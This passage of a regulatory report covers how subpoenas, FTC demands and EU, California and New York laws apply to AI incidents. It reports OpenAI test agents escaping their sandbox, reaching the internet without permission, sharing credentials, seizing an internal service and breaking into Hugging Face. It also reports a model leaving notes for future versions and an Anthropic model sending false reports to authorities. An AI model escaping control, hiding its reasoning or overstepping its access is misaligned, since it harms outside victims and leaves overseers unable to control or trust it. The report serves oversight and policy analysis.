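| Damage | 10 | Documents sufficient to establish every person's losses |
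| Other incidents and tests | 11, 12, 13, 15, 16 | Records of similar behavior, and of other hacking tests |

Request 2 covers all documents about the intrusion or the testing, so it overlaps with most of the other requests. The subpoena cites Alabama's power to investigate deceptive trade practices, but it doesn't name a suspected deception, and none of the 16 requests is specifically about marketing. To bring a deception case, the office would have to connect these records to something OpenAI told consumers.

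The discovery request may be the most revealing. In July, OpenAI said its security team had found the suspicious activity internally, which fits an alert on July 19. Its later report describes earlier signals:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
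- On July 5, after an internal service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. An investigator would want the on-call team's messages from June 27. If the team thought the alert was a harmless quirk of the test, OpenAI had a problem with training or expertise. It would have much more to explain if someone warned that the agents were escaping and a manager overruled them.

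Requests about safeguards also differ from those in a product inquiry. A missing filter in a consumer chatbot is usually a fault, but OpenAI left the filters out of this test on purpose, because the test would otherwise have measured the filters as well as the model. The test plan should explain what was supposed to contain the model without them and who approved the arrangement. OpenAI says its monitors of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding and not on research tests, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A regulator could ask for the analysis behind that estimate.

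Alabama demanded that OpenAI provide the names and contact details of everyone who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of "any model testing". Investigators could then interview these people directly. But OpenAI has to compile the list, so its lawyers, and perhaps its managers, learn who complained. Employees who expect that may not raise concerns.

OpenAI can't fully answer the damage request from its own files. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and only Hugging Face knows what that cost. The subpoena requires OpenAI to identify anyone who has an answer it lacks. Other victims may be harder to find. By July 28, OpenAI had found that the agents also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

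Answers to the requests about other incidents could show whether OpenAI should have expected this one. Several of these requests quote published accounts. Request 15 repeats OpenAI's admission about exposed credentials, and Request 13 quotes a Reuters report that a model had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself". Request 16 covers every test that prompted a model to attempt advanced hacking, including those in which nothing went wrong.

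A literal response to the subpoena could be enormous. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers had tens of thousands of possible incidents to look into that September, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Many may turn out to be trivial, but the subpoena sets no minimum level of seriousness.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

The fever medicine example involved a single reply, but an agent may take thousands of steps, and several agents may divide the work. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a Hugging Face timeline that covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour. No one could read that many quickly, so Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze its log. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the log was full of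 attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes between what the models did, what their environment allowed, and what Hugging Face was able to confirm, each of which depends on different records.

| Record | What it can establish | Example from July 2026 |
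|---|---|---|
| Test plan and settings | The task, and which protections were off | ExploitGym without the product filters |
| Agent transcripts | Each command, its result and the model's written reasoning | Agents were looking for the test's answers |
| Messages between agents | Whether one agent built on another's work | Agents shared credentials on the message board |
| Network and account logs | Which systems an agent reached | Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation |
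| Alerts and staff messages | Who knew what, and when | The advice on June 27 to let the test continue |
| Saved copy of the model | Whether the behavior recurs | OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it |

Neither company could have explained the incident alone. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI had seen strange behavior in its own systems, but on July 19 it had no evidence of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had also turned up the same account.

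If OpenAI had deleted those files before copying them, it would have lost this link. Security staff often face the same choice, because wiping the affected machines is the quickest way to remove an intruder but can destroy the evidence. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline but kept its storage.

Even good logs may not show which agent was responsible if agents share a login. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same login for the internal service. Suppose 200 agents share one login, and the log shows that one of them used it to download a file at 2:14 p.m. Investigators would have to search all 200 transcripts for a matching command, and they might pick the wrong agent if the log and transcript clocks were two minutes apart. A separate login for each run would avoid most of this work.

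The written reasoning in a transcript helps explain an agent's purpose, but the commands are better evidence of what it did. This reasoning may omit the real reasons for the agent's actions, as OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra suggest.

A company that has saved the model can repeat the test under different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This result matters to a consumer protection agency because consumers use ChatGPT, not the research setup. It is little help in judging the danger to companies like Hugging Face if OpenAI keeps running tests without those protections.

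Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to preserve anything that may be relevant and report any loss immediately. For each document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also supply the dates when electronic files were created and last changed, which could expose a test plan written after the test.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines that will create new records. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After another incident, a regulator could compare the time of each alert with the time someone acted on it.

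### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation that summer. Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have been the original reason for it.

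Safety incidents were a main subject of the FTC's civil investigative demands of October 14. Each is more than twice as long as the 2023 demand. Curi, relying on an anonymous source, reports that they also cover safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC confirmed that it sent the demands but has not published the text, so outsiders can't compare the questions with Alabama's.

Asking for marketing and incident records together makes sense for a deception case, because the FTC could compare them if a company had advertised its careful testing while its staff were dealing with escaped agents. An unfairness case over the break-in would be harder, since the FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers, or a likelihood of it, and the immediate victim was a technology company. A public interest law group has already made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on September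 29, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice that threatened the public with serious harm.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them. A log may show that a test continued after an alert, but usually only testimony from the people involved can explain why. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

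The FTC also planned to question outside organizations. One is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to CBS reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a subject of the investigation. METR would at least be a useful witness, because OpenAI had engaged it and another group, Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. However, evaluators often depend on developers for access, and developers may show them less if they expect the FTC to collect the files. As of October 26, the FTC was still saying it would send demands to more organizations.

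### The federal instruction to report incidents

Regulators send subpoenas and civil investigative demands after learning that something may be wrong. On October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to come forward themselves. According to its statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm.

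The task force was responding to a disclosure by Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

The task force called reporting "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but its statement cites no statute and specifies no penalty. Ignoring it is therefore probably not punishable in itself, unlike breaking a statutory reporting duty. The statement does refer to a memorandum of understanding with leading AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the September accord with those companies "morally binding",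 which is weaker than legally binding.

Companies still have a practical reason to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC, which, unlike the task force, can compel companies to provide information. A company that hides an incident from the task force may later have to explain it to the FTC under oath.

The statement doesn't define "incident" either. The closest thing to a definition is in the plans for a reporting system, which Stan says should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules) and "other issues". Anthropic's visa applications would have to count as "other issues", since anyone can open the form and the model didn't break into anything. If OpenAI had done the same, Alabama's wording might not cover it at all, because the state's request about other intrusions is limited to unauthorized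 access.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Until the task force sets a deadline for reports, companies have to guess what "immediately" means. Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. The task force warned all companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not say whether Anthropic had been late.

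## What must developers document before any inquiry arrives?

A regulator can't obtain a record that a company never made. When Canada's privacy regulators wanted to know how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about people, OpenAI had never measured it. Legislators try to prevent such gaps with standing documentation duties, which require developers to keep, publish or file certain records even if no one has opened an inquiry. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest of these duties, while California and New York have narrower laws that focus on catastrophes.

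### The EU's technical documentation

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and fit into many products, took effect on August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. As 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The main duties of model developers stayed the same. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, marks no amendments.

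Article 53 requires a developer to write technical documentation for regulators, prepare a second set of information for companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. The minimum contents of the technical documentation are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, its release date, its license and the rules for using it;
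- its architecture (basic design) and number of parameters;
- the training methods, the main design choices with the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for;
- the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources or bias;
- the computing power and time that training took;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

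A developer that follows this list already has answers to most of what the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023 about training. The reasons for design choices may be the most useful part. If a developer rewarded its model for sounding confident, the file should record that choice and the reason for it, written before anyone complained. However, the annex requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so one company might write ten pages and another 200.

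The developer has to give regulators the technical documentation only when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. Under the Commission's *Annex XII*, companies that build on the model get less information. For example, a startup that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model should learn what the model can and can't do, how to connect to it, and broadly where its training data came from, but the annex doesn't entitle it to figures on computing power or energy.

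A developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the public summary.

The FTC's 2025 order left open whether fine-tuning another company's model counts as developing one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cutoff of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, a company could use up to about 10^24 to fine-tune it without taking on a provider's duties.

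Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show developers how to comply. Its Model Documentation Form combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII into one template and indicates whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market and to answer requests from those companies, normally within 14 days.

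Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

The form wouldn't solve the fever medicine case, because it documents models, not the changing system prompts in each product.

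### The public summary of training data

The summary of training content is public and must follow a template from the AI Office. The developer gives the approximate amount of data and describes its sources under separate headings, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. It must also name any commercially available models that generated synthetic text.

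For scraped data, the developer lists the 10% of scraped internet domains from which it took the most content, though smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper could probably find out from the list whether the developer had used its website, but the owner of a small blog might not, because the developer could have scraped the blog without listing it.

Developers don't have to list individual web pages or works in the template, partly to protect trade secrets. Readers can't use it to find out whether a dataset contained a particular person's details.

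### Extra records for the most capable models

The Act imposes more duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that come from the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if it is below the threshold.

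Developers have to notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must add to the technical documentation a detailed description of how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. This gives a developer less room to report only the standard it had set than the FTC's Specification 12 did. The documentation must also describe any red-teaming and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components work together.

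Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, they record this work in two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company will assess risks and decide which are acceptable. The company then writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and normally sends it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

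In the Model Report, the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would make that explanation invalid, and how it decided to go ahead. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A specialist can use these to check whether a test makes sense. For example, if every supposed hacking task is a quiz question, a low score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in real attacks. Five samples are too few to show how often a model fails.

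The Code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies have to consider other systemic risks too, but a problem can be serious for the people affected without being systemic. For example, the invented company released version 4 of its chatbot although it fell short of the company's own standard for conversations about self-harm, and that decision could easily be missing from its Model Report. Even for the four main risks, the Code requires companies to report the safeguards they use, but not to list all those they rejected.

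The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment.

### How the Commission can check the records

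The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation a developer has already prepared and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer follows the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer's lawyers can send the answers, but the company remains responsible for any that are incomplete or misleading.

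The AI Office can also test a model itself, but must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the written information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

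This power gives the AI Office a considerable advantage over the regulators in Canada, who asked to examine OpenAI's systems and were refused. It resembles the power that Australia's eSafety commissioner has called for. The AI Office would still depend on the developer having kept the version that caused the problem.

A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or supplies misleading information can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets this maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with €200 million, since 3% would be only €6 million. The fine applies only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

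In the most serious cases, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict its model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But the Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

The AI Office soon used its formal powers, sending its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission didn't name the dozens of companies it asked, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

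The break-in at Hugging Face then became the first real test. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of it under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to 高. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said developers should get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October 9, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about several attacks by their models (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI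 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Even a complete technical file written before a release couldn't contain most of this information.

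Bloomberg reported that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies can plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, which happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

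The Commission can counter that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and that such an assessment has little value if it ignores the tests. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the break-in, on the EU market by July, the exemption also fits that model less well than OpenAI's unreleased research model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

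### California's safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the example model with 200 billion parameters would need a Model Report in Europe but no report under SB 53.

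A count of operations is easy to check but measures danger poorly. If engineers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the new model can fall below the threshold without being any safer.

The law's main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and manage internal use of their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days, which gives outsiders a dated record of how the company's rules have changed.

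The framework is binding on the company that wrote it. If a developer promises to test every model for a month but tests one for only a week, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

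Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries don't have to be public and are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. A model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the summaries may be more useful to the state than another report on a finished product.

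SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot worsened the depression of 10,000 teenagers in separate conversations, the harm wouldn't meet this definition, although it could easily involve more suffering than an incident that did.

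Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of a critical safety incident covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
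- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the last item could have made it reportable. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, but that does not establish that they deceived OpenAI, and lawyers could also dispute how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. An incident can therefore be serious enough for subpoenas and still not clearly require a report under SB 53.

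The law also protects whistleblowers. A large developer must set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and share the concerns with its directors and officers every quarter. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thinks a new voice feature is bad for lonely 14-year-olds would have to look to other laws for protection.

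California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. A developer that breaks many rules could owe much more, but the damage to its reputation may well matter more to it than the fine.

### California's training-data law

A separate California law, AB 2013, has no size threshold and applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022, and available to Californians. Before releasing or substantially modifying a system, developers must post documentation about its training data on their websites, according to a legislative summary published by CalMatters.

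The developer must document the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when it collected the data, and whether it bought or licensed any of it. It must also document whether the data contained personal information or copyrighted works, and whether it used synthetic data.

The EU's template requires more detail about scraped websites than California's AB 2013 does. Under AB 2013, a developer might write that it collected publicly available text from the internet between 2019 and 2025 and that some of it was under copyright, which would add very little for a reader who already assumed this. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and has no penalty of its own, so enforcing it would probably mean using California's general law against unfair business practices.

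### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. It now uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

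Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish transparency reports, which they can probably base on the ones they write for California.

New York goes further than California in a few respects. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that developers must also file disclosures with the state. A large developer's disclosures identify the company, its contacts and its principal owners, so New York will routinely collect some of the information the FTC had to order companies to provide. According to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

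The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It may therefore be able to fill gaps without waiting for the legislature. The department already supervises banks and insurers, which file regular reports and expect detailed questions about them.

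Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. When Governor Hochul announced the deal in December 2025, her office said the maximum would be $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature originally passed allowed up to $30 million.

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. If the incident qualified under each set of rules and the reporting periods began that day, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report it in New York, July 25 under the EU's Code of Practice, and August 4 in California. But the date when a company "discovers" an incident is open to argument, and OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs as early as May.

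Both state laws could also change or lose force. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a lighter national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Federal promises in place of a federal law

The US government briefly had a reporting requirement of its own. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, the results of their red-teaming and how they protected the model weights. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the detailed rules for regular reports.

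The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president on September 29, 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House set a December 31 deadline for both, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

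An auditor could provide an outside check on whether a company follows its own rules, and the state laws mostly lack such a check. Whether this works will depend on what the auditors can see and who gets their reports. An auditor who reads only the safety framework can confirm only that it exists, but one who can also read alerts and staff messages could have asked OpenAI why its hacking tests resumed so soon after agents had taken over an internal service.

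The accord has no penalties, but its commitments may still have legal consequences. If a company tells consumers that independent auditors check its safety, but the auditors never get access to its tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

### What the standing records leave out

The table compares these duties with the four categories of information regulators have requested. The EU column includes the Code of Practice. Many duties apply only to the largest models or companies.

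| Category | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Mainly available through an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and public claims | Developer's identity, rules for using the model | Contact details, intended uses, safety framework | The same, plus principal owners | Revenue by product and age group, investors' contractual rights, plans to increase use, tests of advertising |
| Model and how the developer built it | Architecture, training, data, computing power, energy | Summary of training data, basic facts about the model | Basic facts about the model | Character prompts, full history of system prompts, reviewers' instructions |
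| Risk assessment before release | Evaluation results, red-teaming, reasons for accepting systemic risks | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Similar to California | Rejected safeguards, approver's job title, tests for everyday harms such as emotional reliance |
| Monitoring after release | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Complaints, hours of use, failed age checks, employee warnings |

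The last column has some exceptions. Publicly traded companies publish their total revenue, and EU privacy law requires companies to keep records of how they use personal data. Some reviewers' instructions may also appear in a detailed EU file, because Annex XI covers training methods. But the documents these laws require would not show a regulator what one chatbot earns from teenagers, or how many parents complained about it in March.

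The gaps mostly follow from each law's purpose. The EU's technical file describes a model, which may run in hundreds of products, so it can't include complaints about every product. California and New York wrote their laws to prevent catastrophes, and a company's advertising income has little to do with whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The FTC's 2025 order concerned the effects of chatbots on young people, and income and hours of use are central to that subject.

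It is less obvious why developers don't have to document the safeguards they reject, since these matter for catastrophes as well. Suppose a company considers isolating its hacking tests from every outside network, decides that this would slow research too much, and relies on a weaker barrier. The company can truthfully describe the weaker barrier as a safeguard in its published framework. The state would learn that the company had considered a stronger one only if the company volunteered it, an employee came forward or someone issued a subpoena. The EU's requirement to justify accepting a risk comes closest to requiring this disclosure, since it would be hard to write an honest justification without mentioning the alternative.

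Employee warnings are missing for a different reason. California gives certain staff a protected way to report danger, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, but both depend on someone choosing to use them. The FTC's order required the companies to provide the warnings, so it also covered those from people who would never have contacted a regulator.

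## What can a company refuse to hand over?

A developer is probably more reluctant to give a regulator warnings from its own staff than most other records. US law allows companies to object to a demand, but embarrassment isn't a valid ground, and most valid grounds protect only particular documents.

### The test from Morton Salt

Courts still use a test from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order about their business practices, and Morton Salt and another company resisted. The Court sided with the FTC, holding that an agency can investigate because it suspects a violation, or "even just because it wants assurance" that there is none.

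Under the test, a court will enforce a demand if:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant.

A court would probably enforce the FTC's 2025 order. Like the order to the salt producers, it relies on Section 6(b), and its long definitions make it specific. Courts judge relevance against the agency's stated purpose. The resolution behind the 2025 study covers companies' advertising, safety and data handling, so questions about complaints and age checks are clearly relevant. A question about a developer's military contracts would be much harder to justify.

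The FTC can make relevance easier to show by stating a broad purpose for an investigation. In November 2023, it authorized compulsory process in investigations of AI products and services for ten years. Little of an AI developer's business is clearly outside that scope.

Alabama's request to identify everyone who ever raised a safety or security concern about "any model testing" looks easier to challenge as too broad. A literal answer would include, for example, an engineer who once asked for a stronger password on a test server. A judge would probably narrow the request rather than cancel it.

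A demand can also fail if it is unduly burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a demand is unduly burdensome only if it threatens to seriously disrupt the company's normal operations.

Suppose a request for staff concerns captures three million chat messages, and reviewers who cost $100 an hour can each check 50 messages an hour. The review takes 60,000 hours and costs $6 million. That is 0.03% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, which few judges would call an undue burden, but 60% for a startup that earns $10 million.

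### From negotiation to a court order

Companies usually negotiate first. Under the 2023 CID, OpenAI had to arrange a phone call with the FTC's lawyers within 14 days, according to The National (2023). The FTC's rules require such a meeting before a company can petition to limit or quash a demand. FTC staff may agree to a later deadline, a sample of the records instead of all of them, or a search limited to the files of a few employees.

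A petition is due within 20 days of service, or by the demand's own deadline if that comes sooner, unless staff allow more time. The company has to raise all its objections in the petition, because a court may refuse to consider any that it left out. The FTC, which issued the demand, also rules on the petition. It publishes petitions and its rulings, apart from confidential details, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a good reason not to file one.

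If the Commission rejects the petition, the company can wait for the FTC to go to court. A CID carries no penalty until a federal judge orders the company to comply, after which refusal is contempt of court. The company generally can't go to a judge first, so the FTC decides whether and when the dispute reaches a court. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) traces this rule to a 1927 Supreme Court case. Waiting is riskier with a 6(b) order because of the daily penalties.

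Cooperation doesn't always end the dispute either. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, says it responded to a 2025 civil investigative demand (CID) with more than 41,000 pages and at least ten working sessions. FTC staff kept asking for more, and the Commission rejected NewsGuard's petition.

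### Lawyers' advice and incident reports

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged. If an OpenAI engineer had emailed the company's lawyers on June 27 to ask whether it was legally required to tell anyone about that day's alert, OpenAI could withhold the email and the reply, but not the alert or the on-call team's discussion of it.

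The work-product doctrine protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Companies often invoke it for reports on data breaches, with mixed results. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from the US bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. The next year, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

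In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the documents from an investigation it had run to help its lawyers after a data breach. Target had also run a separate, ordinary investigation of the breach.

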